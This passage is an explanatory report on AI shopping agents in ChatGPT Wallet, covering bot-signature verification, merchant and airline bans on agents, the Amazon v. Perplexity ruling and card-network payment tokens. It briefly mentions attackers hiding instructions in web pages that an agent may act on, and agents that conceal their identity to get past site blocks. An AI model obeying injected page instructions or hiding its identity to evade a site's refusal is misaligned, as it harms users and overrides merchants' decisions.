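Many sites pass a request through several systems before it reaches the shop's own software, and one of them may remove headers it doesn't recognize. If the signature is checked after that, the agent looks like any unsigned bot. OpenAI tells merchants with blocked traffic to confirm that their proxies, the servers that relay requests, preserve all three headers. A proxy can also break the check by changing the host name or the path, because the rebuilt text will no longer match what the agent signed.

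A merchant can also write a rule for the wrong bot. The name "ChatGPT Wallet" doesn't appear in OpenAI's instructions, because the services identify the agent by names from earlier products. OpenAI also operates GPTBot and ChatGPT-User, which opens web pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question, but allowlisting those two does not admit dots. A shop that blocked "ChatGPT Agent" in 2025 to keep out an experimental product may now be turning away customers' orders.

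Even when the signature and name are correct, the merchant may be blocking all bots in the Agent category. Cloudflare's settings for AI bots block verified bots as well as unverified ones, so a signed request can still be stopped. The signature makes the block more reliable, because Cloudflare can tell exactly which requests to stop.

Bot scores can cause the same problem. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* reports that the company's cloud browser service, Browser Rendering, signs its requests and always receives a bot score of 1, the score for automated traffic. If other signed bots score 1 too, all three imaginary shops in the previous section would challenge or block them unless the shops made an exception. That may help explain why ChatGPT Agent's signature didn't get it past Turnstile in the tests by Fayolle and colleagues.

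Some checks happen later in the visit. In 2026 Cloudflare introduced Precursor, which watches a visitor's behavior throughout a session and can change the bot score in response. Cloudflare gives the example of a merchant that leaves most of its site open and requires a challenge only at checkout. A dot could then browse the site, ask the user to approve the purchase, and meet its first challenge when it tries to pay.

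### Agents that do not sign

A dot that shops from OpenAI's cloud should sign every request. OpenAI says each request from its cloud browser includes the three headers, and Cloudflare labels that traffic "dots, OpenAI". PyTorchKR describes dots as having their own cloud computer and browser.

The help page covers only the cloud browser, not whether an OpenAI agent also signs requests it makes from a user's own computer or phone. Signing there would be harder because OpenAI would have to either put a private key on the device, where someone might extract it, or sign each request on its own servers. An agent on a home computer would have a household IP address, which might help it pass the first filter, but without a signature the shop would have no proof that the agent was OpenAI's.

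Many agents from other companies, including the other five that Fayolle and colleagues tested, don't sign their requests. Cloudflare's first group of signed agents contained ChatGPT Agent, Goose (from the payments company Block), and the cloud browser services Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

To identify agents that don't sign their requests, a site has to rely on fingerprinting, which can miss them. In Cloudflare's monitoring of logins and sign-ups, requests from AI assistants that it doesn't recognize appear as ordinary traffic. An agent's operator therefore has reasons both to sign and not to. Signing is the surest way into a shop that welcomes agents, but it also makes the agent easy for other sites to refuse.

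### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature from chatgpt.com proves that someone with OpenAI's private key signed a request for the requested page on the merchant's site within the signature's validity period. Unless the key has leaked, that means OpenAI operates the agent. The merchant can check this on the first page request, before the agent does anything else.

The signature doesn't identify the user. Cloudflare's bot directory entry, *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent*, lists the agent's access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control it. The requests that Castle and Willison recorded three days apart carry the same key ID, so OpenAI was evidently using one key for different people's agents.

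A signature may not show which OpenAI product sent the agent. The help page is about ChatGPT Work, Cloudflare labels the traffic "dots, OpenAI" and Akamai calls it ChatGPT Agent. A merchant that admits the agent to get orders may also be admitting it when users only want to compare prices.

Cloudflare acknowledged in *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) that servers receive requests from an intermediary and lack information about the person behind it. A partial remedy is a tool that shows merchants which of their customer accounts an AI assistant is signing in to. Rijo reported in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) that sites can use a hashed user ID, a code that stands for one account, to act against that account without blocking everyone who uses the same agent.

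That tool was still in early access when Cloudflare added the AI assistant data, which covers only logins and sign-ups. The data can't help with a guest checkout, where there is no account, and a stolen account looks the same as one its owner is using. According to PyTorchKR, OpenAI's Playbook tells merchants to have their fraud systems read signals about the user from a separate header called Forwarded.

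A signature also doesn't prove that the user approved the purchase. In Castle's example, the signed text has no field for an item, an amount or an approval. The card networks are adding their own check. Mastercard's developer guide describes how sites use the same signatures to look up an agent in a registry of certified agents. Certification shows that the networks have vetted the agent, but it isn't evidence about a particular order.

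### The standard in late 2026

RFC 9421 is a finished standard, but Web Bot Auth is less settled. Google's guide still called it an experimental protocol as of June 2026. OpenAI already signs requests with it, and the four services named in OpenAI's instructions verify those signatures, so merchants that use those services don't have to wait for the IETF to finish the standard. Merchants that write their own verification code take on more risk, because they may have to update it if the format changes.

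The IETF may also consider whom an agent is acting for. In early November 2026, Cloudflare proposed a joint effort to identify and manage agents that act for people. Rijo reported that a new coalition, whose members had not been named, would take agent identity to the IETF.

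## Businesses that refuse agents on purpose, and what the law allows

A shop that can verify OpenAI's signature can also use it to turn bots away. United Airlines banned AI agents from booking its flights two days before ChatGPT Wallet launched, and Amazon had been fighting shopping agents for about a year by then. Both companies were blocking agents on purpose. Amazon also sued Perplexity, the developer of one such agent, and lost an important appeal in August 2026. That ruling limits the laws a shop can use against an agent's developer, but it doesn't require any shop to let agents in.

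### United Airlines' ban

On 11 November 2026, United Airlines announced restrictions on personal AI agents it has not authorized. United's *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) covers the airline's own digital platforms and the travel agencies and aggregators that also sell its flights. The ban would therefore also apply to a dot that found a United seat on another company's travel site. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026) named dots and Meta's Muse as examples of the agents consumers are turning to.

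United also changed its contract of carriage, the terms that passengers accept when they book. *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* (Schlappig, 2026) quotes the new clause, which prohibits using AI agents to make, modify or service a ticket or to buy anything else from the airline. The definition of an agent includes software that only searches for flights, and it applies "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions". A user who approves a fare in ChatGPT Wallet with a fingerprint would therefore still break the contract, unless United had authorized the agent.

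According to *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026), an article on a small AI news site, United can cancel any reservation that an unauthorized agent makes. A passenger could then lose a seat they had already paid for, and other fares may have gone up by then. In its announcement, United promises guidance for customers whose agent has done something they didn't intend, but it doesn't mention cancellations or explain what happens to bookings that agents made before the ban.

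The airline gave three reasons:

- Account security. Customers who share their login with an AI assistant may expose sensitive information. Cross lists what a United account can reveal: the balance of frequent-flyer miles, payment details and travel plans.
- Unintended actions. An agent might buy something, change the account or spend miles when the customer didn't want it to.
- Federal rules. At check-in, a person has to acknowledge that their bags contain no banned substances, such as explosives.

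The federal rule is a good reason to keep agents away from check-in, but not from booking. An airline could sell a ticket to an agent and ask the passenger to check in personally. The wallet's approval step reduces the risk of an unintended purchase, though it may not help with miles, since spending them doesn't always require a card. The security concern is strongest when an agent signs in to a customer's account.

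United may also have commercial reasons. Cross attributes two to Scott Kirby, the airline's chief executive: United doesn't want agents to come between it and its passengers, and flight searches by bots already cost it money. But the article doesn't quote Kirby on either point. Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026), which excerpts the CBS report, quotes Henry Harteveldt, an aviation analyst at Atmosphere Research Group, making both points. The points plausibly describe United's interests, but Kirby may not have made them.

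Aviation Week's *AI Airline Retailing* also describes a fear in the industry that airlines will lose influence over prices, loyalty schemes and customer relationships if agents control booking. It reports a warning from the hotel business, where many companies reportedly gave online travel agencies too much power decades ago in return for short-term sales.

Schlappig, who writes about air travel and loyalty programs, questioned whether protecting customers was United's real motive. Schlappig noted that the wording is so broad that it could also affect tools for finding seats that travelers can book with miles. United had pointed to similar restrictions in banking, but a Slashdot reader rejected that comparison because airlines have always relied on travel agents and automated booking systems. Another reader expected airlines to adjust their policies once the law is clear about who is responsible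 when an AI agent buys the wrong ticket.

### Amazon's objections to shopping agents

Amazon blocked Meta's Muse assistant on the evening of 20 September 2026, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from it. Customers who had sent Muse to shop there saw a message that an unauthorized agent's access violated Amazon's Conditions of Use. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon complained Meta had never told it that Muse would access the store. Amazon also said that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details.

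Before the block, Meta had said that Muse cannot see people's passwords or payment methods, because they are in secure storage that the agent can use without reading. This is consistent with Amazon's complaint about storage, since a shop may object to a service holding a customer's password even if the AI model never sees it.

Dots would avoid some of these objections because they sign their requests and the wallet keeps the user's real card number from them. But Amazon's checkout requires a login, so a dot would still need access to the customer's account.

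Even an agent with no security problems would need Amazon's consent. Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson said that companies whose agents shop elsewhere should operate openly and "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". Hendrickson compared these companies to food delivery apps, which take orders for restaurants, and to online travel agencies, which sell airlines' seats. On this view, a customer's permission isn't enough. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. Hendrickson's statement doesn't confirm this, but the same principle would cover dots.

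Some of Amazon's objections concern its business more than its customers' security. In a letter to Perplexity on 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity's agent didn't let customers add products to existing deliveries, which can reduce the number of shipments. Amazon told Business Insider that agents also bypass its personalized recommendations. According to eMarketer's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, Amazon also argued that it has to filter out AI-generated views before it charges advertisers.

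In *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, Bishop (2026) saw the Muse block as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship when an agent does the buying. A shop that loses this relationship could still make the sale, but it would have fewer chances to recommend another product or show an advertisement. Two days after the block, in *Amazon’s fight with Meta*, Bishop (2026) asked whether the big platforms would agree on rules for agents and how money would move between them.

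### Banks, and companies that admit agents

JPMorgan Chase blocks unauthorized agents from its platforms on privacy and security grounds, according to Cross. The Next Web named Schwab on the wallet's launch day as another company that keeps agents out, but there is less information about Schwab. Neither firm's website is a retail checkout. An agent that signs in to a bank or brokerage might check a balance or move money, and a mistake there could cost far more than a mistaken retail purchase.

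These blocks don't necessarily affect purchases elsewhere. JPMorgan, which also issues cards, can refuse to let an agent sign in to its website but still approve a charge that agent makes at a shop. American Express has taken a similar position on the wallet and its own online accounts.

Other businesses want the traffic, including Walmart, despite the trouble Muse had with its checks. Southwest Airlines has built a plugin that lets ChatGPT users browse its flights and then go to its website. Cross presents this as the opposite of United's policy. But as Cross describes it, the plugin doesn't let an agent pay on Southwest's site, so it is weaker evidence that Southwest accepts agent purchases.

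Delta offers its own assistant, which can book and change flights after a customer signs in. Delta says it has no partnership with outside agents. That doesn't necessarily mean it blocks them, though Cross describes them as locked out. Delta's position does show that a business can like the technology and still want to control the agent that uses it.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The court case concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon for the user. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not have permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to put a name in its User-Agent header that would have let Amazon recognize and block the Assistant.

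Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, arguing that it made no difference if Perplexity's "trespass involves code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity had already called Amazon's legal threats bullying, and it presented the dispute as a matter of people's freedom to choose their own AI assistant.

Amazon sued under two anti-hacking laws, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California statute. To win under the CFAA, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorization, obtained information that way and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

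On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that would have kept Comet's agent out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. She found that Perplexity entered these accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon", according to Courthouse News. She gave Amazon's refusal more weight than the customer's consent, though according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), she considered it a close question.

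The order never took effect. Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. The court put the order on hold during the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March. At the June hearing, one judge worried about "unintended consequences" if the court upheld the order, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026).

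On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit vacated (canceled) the injunction and sent the case back to the lower court. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, according to FindLaw. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

### Who "accesses" the website

The appeal depended on whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all. To answer this, the judges looked at how Comet works. They relied on a description in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity. A purchase proceeds like this:

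1. The browser on the customer's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from that computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the page.
4. The Assistant follows those instructions in the customer's browser, which again communicates with Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers were still in charge because they tell the Assistant what to do in password-protected areas. The judges disagreed, saying that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by itself amount to entering Amazon's computers.

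The judges then considered whether Perplexity was using the Assistant to gain access. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and the court took "whoever" to mean a person. It held that the Assistant is a tool, however advanced, and that the customer is the one using it. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, reported that Perplexity had compared the Assistant to the Safari browser filling in a customer's address and card number at checkout. Amazon replied that an agent does far more than a traditional browser. The judges didn't settle which comparison was better.

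Earlier cases gave them some guidance. The Ninth Circuit had held Power Ventures liable after the company's own systems caused messages to be sent on Facebook. A lower court had declined to apply the CFAA to a BrandTotal browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant did more than BrandTotal's extension, but with both tools, the company's servers had no direct contact with the website.

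The judges were also concerned that a broad reading of the CFAA, which is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, could expose customers to prosecution for shopping with an agent. Courts usually resolve doubts about a criminal law in favor of the accused. The California claim failed for much the same reason as the federal one.

Amazon also failed to persuade the court that it needed urgent protection. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and abstract. Amazon had argued, for example, that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product. Its cybersecurity concerns didn't convince the judges either. They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

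Chesney had considered whose permission counted, but the Ninth Circuit focused on who had entered the site. It concluded that Perplexity hadn't, so it didn't have to decide whether a customer's permission can override a shop's refusal.

### What the ruling left open

The Ninth Circuit was considering a preliminary injunction, so it judged only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far. It wrote that it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The table separates what the court decided from the questions that remain.

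| Question | Position after the ruling |
|---|---|
| Did Perplexity access Amazon's computers under the two anti-hacking laws? | Probably not, because its customers did |
| Can Amazon prohibit agents in its terms of service? | Yes, the ruling doesn't affect its ability to do so |
| Could Perplexity be liable on other grounds, such as interfering with Amazon's property? | Undecided |
| Would the answer change if an agent's operator contacted the site directly? | Possibly |
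| Can Amazon use software to block agents? | The court did not forbid it |

Contract terms may be a shop's best legal tool. Ropes & Gray cite a case in which the data company hiQ copied public profiles from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit held that this wasn't unauthorized access under the CFAA, but the lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. An agent's developer could similarly be liable for breaking a shop's terms even if it hadn't violated the CFAA.

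On 21 September, the day after Amazon began blocking Muse, it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law, according to Constantin. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The statement could be important if it concerns how Comet reaches Amazon, because the appeal depended on that question.

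A shop's contract claim might be against its own customers, because they are the ones who accept its terms. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the ruling but warned that Perplexity might still face other legal problems. In comments on the same article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asked whether Amazon could now make claims against Perplexity's users. Goldman found the trade-off difficult because people can't reasonably check the terms of every site they visit, but Amazon had made its wishes clear, and websites need some legal power to keep out hostile visitors.

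A shop can stop agent purchases more cheaply by closing an account or canceling an order than by suing its customers, and United's terms give it the right to cancel. A ChatGPT Wallet user who breaks the terms is therefore more likely to lose a booking than to be sued.

OpenAI may have less protection than Perplexity. Comet runs on the customer's computer, but a dot uses a browser in OpenAI's cloud, so OpenAI's servers contact the shop directly. Cooley warns that agents pose a greater legal risk when they don't use the customer's computer as a relay. The court also suggested that the result might differ for a more autonomous agent, so OpenAI's plan to let users delegate purchases entirely could further weaken its position. No court has yet ruled on dots, and OpenAI could still argue that the user is the one shopping.

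Whatever happens to these claims, a shop can still use technical blocks. The Ninth Circuit lifted an order against Perplexity and imposed none on Amazon, so Amazon was free to block Muse less than two weeks after its request for a rehearing failed. Ropes & Gray recommends bot detection, limits on the number of requests and clear contract terms as a business's main defenses. Getting around a technical block may also lead to claims that the court didn't consider. WSGR Data Advisor mentions claims for interference with a business's property or contracts, and claims under the part of US copyright law that forbids bypassing technical protections.

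### Why better detection doesn't end a refusal

A verified signature helps a shop correct an accidental block. At United, the same information would help the airline enforce its ban.

Blocking an agent is much harder when it doesn't identify itself. Amazon tried technical blocks against Comet's Assistant before suing, but they failed to keep it out. Dots identify themselves, so a shop that uses Cloudflare can refuse them with a single setting.

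An operator could try to avoid such refusals by signing requests only at shops that welcome agents and sending unsigned ones elsewhere. But this would give shops reason to distrust the operator, and hiding the agent's identity would invite the same complaint Amazon made about Muse and Comet.

A signature is less useful to United when a dot buys a ticket through a travel agency, because the agency's website receives the signed request and the airline may receive only an ordinary booking. United would probably need the agency to identify agent purchases or refuse them. That could be difficult if the agency wants such customers, and Cross reports that the major online travel agencies are opening up to AI booking.

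Users can buy from the business directly or choose another seller. Changing the refusal would take a new policy, a new law or an agreement between the companies. Amazon and United have both left room for agreements, since they object to "unauthorized" agents, and United has said it will keep evaluating how AI assistants interact with its services. Amazon's comparison with delivery apps suggests it might want OpenAI to ask permission before the first order and perhaps negotiate terms.

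## What the payment token and the card network tell the merchant

At a merchant that accepts agents, a dot pays by entering a payment token in the ordinary card form. The merchant can charge the token as it would charge a card, but nothing in the form shows that an agent filled it in. The card networks designed their agent schemes so that an issuer can recognize an agent purchase from the token, but a merchant has to recognize one from the agent's web requests, which the merchant's fraud system may never receive.

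### From approval to charge

According to PyTorchKR, users add a card to the wallet in a secure form outside the chat, and a payment processor receives the details. OpenAI gets a tokenized version of the card and limited information such as its last four digits. The wallet takes credit cards but not debit or virtual cards. The issuer may ask the user to enter a code or confirm in its app. Chase cardholders must approve the connection in the Chase app, so JPMorgan Chase accepts the wallet despite its ban on unauthorized agents.

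Suppose the user has approved a $90 pair of running shoes. Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants, explains how an agent's token passes through an existing checkout. Together with OpenAI's account of the wallet, it gives these steps:

1. The card network creates a payment token for the purchase.
2. The dot types the token's number, security code and expiration date into the shop's card form.
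3. The shop's payment provider receives the token and the amount, and sends them to the card network.
4. The network matches the token to the real card and asks the issuer to approve a charge of $90.
5. The issuer approves or declines. Its answer returns through the network and the payment provider to the shop.
6. If the issuer has approved, the charge goes to the user's normal card account, and the dot tells the user that the order is complete.

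The guide is slightly inconsistent about who exchanges the token for the real card details in the fourth step. In one passage the payment provider does it, and in another the network does it before the request reaches the issuer. In both versions the merchant never receives the real card number.

A card payment request normally includes the merchant's name and the total but no list of items. The issuer therefore knows that its customer is spending $90 at a shoe shop, and the shop knows which shoes and where to send them. The table shows what each party knows.

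| Party | Real card number | Items ordered | Whether an agent is paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and the dot | Last four digits at most | Yes | Yes |
| Merchant | No | Yes | Only from the agent's web requests |
| Payment provider | Not normally | Only if the merchant sends them | Only if another party reports it |
| Card network | Yes | Not normally | Yes, from the token |
| Issuer | Yes | Not normally | Yes, if the token identifies the purchase as an agent's |

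In many shops, the payment provider supplies the card form and receives the numbers directly. The merchant then doesn't see the full token, only a reference to the payment and perhaps the last four digits.

Those digits can cause confusion later. In OpenAI's demonstration video, a dot buys a gift set for $66.30, then warns the user that the last four digits on the receipt may differ from those on their card. A customer who phones the shop about a missing parcel and gives the last four digits of their physical card may be told that no such order exists.

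### Whether the token changes with each purchase

OpenAI says the card network supplies a token after each approval, which suggests that the token is new each time but doesn't confirm it. Newsroom America's summary of the announcement gives the same order of events and doesn't specify whether the token number is new. A network could also keep the same number and change only the security code.

Mastercard writes that tokens "may be single-use, merchant-specific, or time-limited" depending on what the user has authorized. These limits determine what a thief could do with a stolen token. A single-use token can't be used again once the dot has paid for the shoes, and a merchant-specific token works only at the shoe shop. But a thief could use a token with only a time limit to buy something else until it expired.

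Mastercard also claims that even a compromised agent yields "no usable payment data". That is true of the real card number, but the token has to be usable at least once to make a purchase, so the protection depends on how tightly the network has limited the token.

OpenAI was more specific about its earlier product, Instant Checkout. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the merchant's own payment provider issues a single-use token with a maximum amount and an expiry time. The wallet's token may have similar limits, but the card network issues it, so the spec's rules don't automatically apply.

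If the payment token changes with every purchase, a returning customer appears to the merchant to have a new card each time, which can affect the fraud score.

### Who learns that an agent is paying

Mastercard doesn't allow an AI agent that signs in to a customer's shop account to pay with the card saved there. It says the issuer would have no way to recognize the purchase as an agent's. The payment needs what Mastercard calls an Agentic Token, which lets the issuer recognize the agent's purchase and the network apply the right risk controls.

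The issuer can therefore learn about the agent from the payment itself. In the guide, merchants instead learn about it from the signed web requests that agents send while browsing and paying. The guide doesn't describe any marker in the card form or the issuer's reply that would show the merchant an agent is involved.

A payment provider might notice that the number is a token, because the card networks reserve ranges of numbers for tokens. But that wouldn't show that an agent is paying, because people pay with tokens too, for instance when a shop has replaced their saved card number with one.

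This division lets two companies judge the same purchase with different information. The issuer may know that an agent is paying for the shoes and approve the charge. The shop's fraud software may detect only an unfamiliar card number and a form filled in very quickly, and cancel the order.

Mastercard's guide is evidence of how the networks intend agent payments to work, but it doesn't describe ChatGPT Wallet. Mastercard apparently wrote it before the wallet's launch, since it refers to June 2026 as a future date. Visa and American Express may mark their tokens differently.

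Some shops also use 3-D Secure at this point, in which the issuer asks the cardholder to confirm an online purchase, for example by entering a code. Mastercard warns that a standard 3-D Secure challenge typically fails when an agent is paying, because the agent can't complete it for the cardholder. The user has already approved the shoes with Face ID, but that was OpenAI's check and doesn't satisfy the issuer's challenge.

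Mastercard advises merchants to skip the challenge for agents, or to expect it to fail and not treat the failure as a sign of fraud. A merchant can follow this advice only if it has recognized the agent. A newer version of 3-D Secure may help merchants that haven't, because it lets the issuer send the request to the user's banking app, where the user can answer it in place of the dot.

### How the networks vet agents

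All three networks run certification programs for agents. According to Mastercard, certification checks that the agent confirms who the consumer is and gets explicit authorization, pays with tokens and never holds real card data, accurately records what the consumer asked for, and follows privacy rules. If an agent passes, the network adds it to its registry, which merchants can check directly or through their edge service.

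This means a small shop doesn't have to investigate every company that builds a shopping agent. The shop still has to judge each order, and Mastercard tells merchants to keep their fraud checks running for certified agents.

The Trusted Agent Protocol, part of Visa's Intelligent Commerce program, sets out how agents sign their requests. Visa labels signatures on browsing requests differently from those at checkout, so a merchant can tell whether an agent is comparing prices or about to pay.

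Ortutay and Sweet (2026) reported in *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop* that Visa's June 2026 arrangement with OpenAI could work at any merchant that accepts Visa, while its earlier attempts had covered a single retailer or a small group of enrolled merchants. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, said the company was changing its whole system of tokens and the data it collects around them. Visa wanted to deal with purchases that go wrong even though the customer meant to buy and the merchant processed the order correctly.

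Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* reported that users would be able to set spending caps and restrict which merchants an agent could pay, but that Visa and OpenAI didn't yet know exactly what the product would look like.

**Mastercard Agent Pay** works in much the same way and uses one label for all its signatures. By the time of the guide, Mastercard had completed live agent purchases with Krungthai Card in Thailand and Santander in Latin America.

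**American Express Agentic Commerce Experiences**, or ACE, relies more on the cardholder's app. According to Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, cardholders use the Amex app to authorize particular agents, see which ones are linked and review pending purchases. A service called Intent Intelligence records what the cardholder wants to buy and supplies signals that merchants can use to check the order. American Express is usually both the network and the issuer, so it can create the token and decide whether to approve the charge without having to pass information about the agent to a separate bank.

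Luke Gebb of American Express called ChatGPT Wallet the company's first ACE integration, according to Pogorelec. ACE's developer kit had been available since April, about seven months before the first product used it.

| Scheme | Who is vetted | What the agent signs | Who can check it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | The agent | Web requests, the consumer's identity and a code computed from the card details | Merchants and edge services, with keys from Visa's directory | A related merchant service entered a pilot in April 2026; Visa helped build ChatGPT Wallet |
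| Mastercard Agent Pay | The agent | The same kinds of information, in Mastercard's format | Merchants and edge services, with keys from Mastercard's directory | Live purchases in Thailand and Latin America |
| American Express ACE | The agent, which the cardholder also authorizes in the Amex app | Web requests carry ACE headers; their format is not clear from Mastercard's guides | American Express; merchants can use its signals about intent | Developer kit since April 2026; first integration in November |

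Most of this table's information about Visa and American Express comes from Mastercard. Mastercard is a competitor, but it was writing for merchants that accept all three networks' cards and has little reason to misdescribe the other two. Visa's and American Express's rules may have changed since then.

A network can be "live" worldwide, in the sense that it processes agent purchases, while most shops ignore the extra information that comes with them. The purchases in Thailand show that the payment side works, but not how many merchants there could tell that the buyer was an agent.

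The networks are also trying to keep agents from mistaking a copy of a shop for the real one. A person might notice a misspelled web address that an agent overlooks. All three networks plan to let merchants register and prove their identity to agents, but this was still in development when Mastercard wrote its guides, and merchants didn't have to take part.

### Where ChatGPT fits in

Mastercard describes ChatGPT's agent as one that signs requests independently, with a general label and OpenAI's own key, rather than one that the card networks have certified. A shop that trusts only keys from the networks' directories would therefore not recognize a dot, even though the networks helped build its wallet.

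It isn't clear whether dots have also joined the networks' registries. Gebb's statement shows that the wallet takes part in American Express's scheme, but a wallet can use a network's tokens without its agent sending that network's credentials to each website.

A merchant that copied only the first signature-checking example in Mastercard's guide would reject the ChatGPT request printed later in the same guide. The example accepts only Visa's two labels and rejects any signature that is valid for more than eight minutes. The ChatGPT request carries the general label and is valid for an hour, so it would fail both checks. The merchant would also reject Mastercard's own agents, because their label isn't on the list.

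The guide tells merchants to check for both kinds of label and provides separate code for ChatGPT. A developer who read all of it would probably avoid the mistake. But if they fixed only the label check and kept the eight-minute limit, their code would still reject the request.

Many agents have no credentials from any network. Mastercard gives the example of OpenClaw, which people can run on their own computers. Mastercard asks merchants not to block such agents just because they lack credentials, since real customers use them, and to apply the same checks they use for any online card payment.

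### What an agent can sign at checkout

A signature on a web request identifies the agent's operator but not the customer. Visa and Mastercard let certified agents add two signed pieces of information that give the merchant more than the operator's identity.

The first is an ID token, which identifies a particular consumer. Unlike a payment token, it can't be used to pay. The merchant can use it to find the customer's record and apply their loyalty discount, or to see that fifty agents from the same data center represent fifty different people. Visa's version can also include a device identifier, a location or a loyalty number.

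The second concerns the card details. According to Mastercard, the agent computes a hash, a short code that changes completely if any of the underlying data changes. It does this from four items:

- the 13- to 19-digit account number
- the month of expiration
- the year of expiration
- the security code

The agent signs the hash and sends it with the form. The merchant computes its own hash from the form data it receives and compares the two. If they differ, a malicious script on the page may have altered the numbers, or the agent may have made a typing error. Mastercard tells merchants to decline the payment in either case.

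Both pieces of information carry the same random value as the signature on the web request, so a thief can't take them from one order and use them in another.

These checks would give a shop better evidence than a bare token, but the shop would have to look for the extra data, fetch the right key and compare the results. If a payment provider supplies the shop's card form, the provider would have to compute the hash, because the shop doesn't receive the full card number or the security code.

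The hash also covers only the card details. If a dot put two pairs of shoes in the basket when the user had asked for one, the hash would still match. It isn't clear whether dots send either piece of information.

### Mandates that record what the user authorized

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as an open standard for payments by agents. It deals with the order itself. Its main element is the mandate, a digital document the user signs to record what they have authorized. Others can check the signature with a public key, as a site does with a signed web request.

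The first version had three kinds of mandate:

| Mandate | When it applies | What it records | Who mainly relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The user will not be there when the agent buys | What the agent may buy, and limits such as price and time | The merchant |
| Cart | The user is there to approve a specific basket | The exact items, price, delivery details and payment method | The merchant |
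| Payment | With the payment, in either case | That an agent took part, and whether the user was present | The card network and the issuer |

If the user wants to review the running shoes before paying, AP2 uses a cart mandate. The shop signs the cart, committing to sell those shoes at $90, and the user then signs the same cart on their own device. Afterwards, neither side can plausibly claim that the order was for a different size or price.

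If the user instead tells the agent to buy the shoes as soon as they cost less than $80, there is no final basket to approve yet. The user signs an intent mandate with that limit, and the agent attaches it when it finds a suitable offer. This gives the shop weaker evidence, because someone still has to judge whether the shoes in the basket match the instruction. A price limit is easy to check, but the judgment is harder if the user asked for something like "comfortable shoes for a beginner".

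Like Mastercard's Agentic Token, the payment mandate contains information for the issuer about the agent. The mandate also includes whether a person was present, which could matter a great deal if OpenAI lets users delegate purchases entirely.

ChatGPT Wallet's approval screen shows much of the same information as a cart mandate, including the merchant and the delivery details. Under AP2, the merchant gets a signed mandate that it can check before shipping. A dot instead fills in a normal checkout page, which has fields for a name, an address and a card but none for a mandate. The approval record may help in a dispute, but by then the merchant has already accepted or refused the order.

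In *SoK*, a survey of agent payment security, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) classed AP2 as a research proposal with no widely adopted reference implementation as of early 2026. They also warned that protocols like it leave gaps in authorization. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and the agent may act on them. A cart mandate helps against this if the user reads the basket carefully before signing, while an intent mandate helps only if the attacker's purchase falls outside its limits.

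Mastercard and Google have since developed a related format called Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard released as open source in March 2026. It links the consumer's identity, their instructions to the agent and the outcome of the purchase. Each party sees only the part it needs, so the issuer could confirm that the user had authorized a purchase without learning details such as shoe size. Mastercard says the format works with AP2 and other companies' protocols.

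Verifiable Intent was at version 0.1 when Mastercard described it, so merchants could not yet expect to receive it routinely. Adyen and Checkout.com, both OpenAI's partners for the wallet, are among the companies integrating it. They might eventually be able to pass this evidence to shops that use them, although neither partnership guarantees it.

### What the merchant's fraud system still doesn't see

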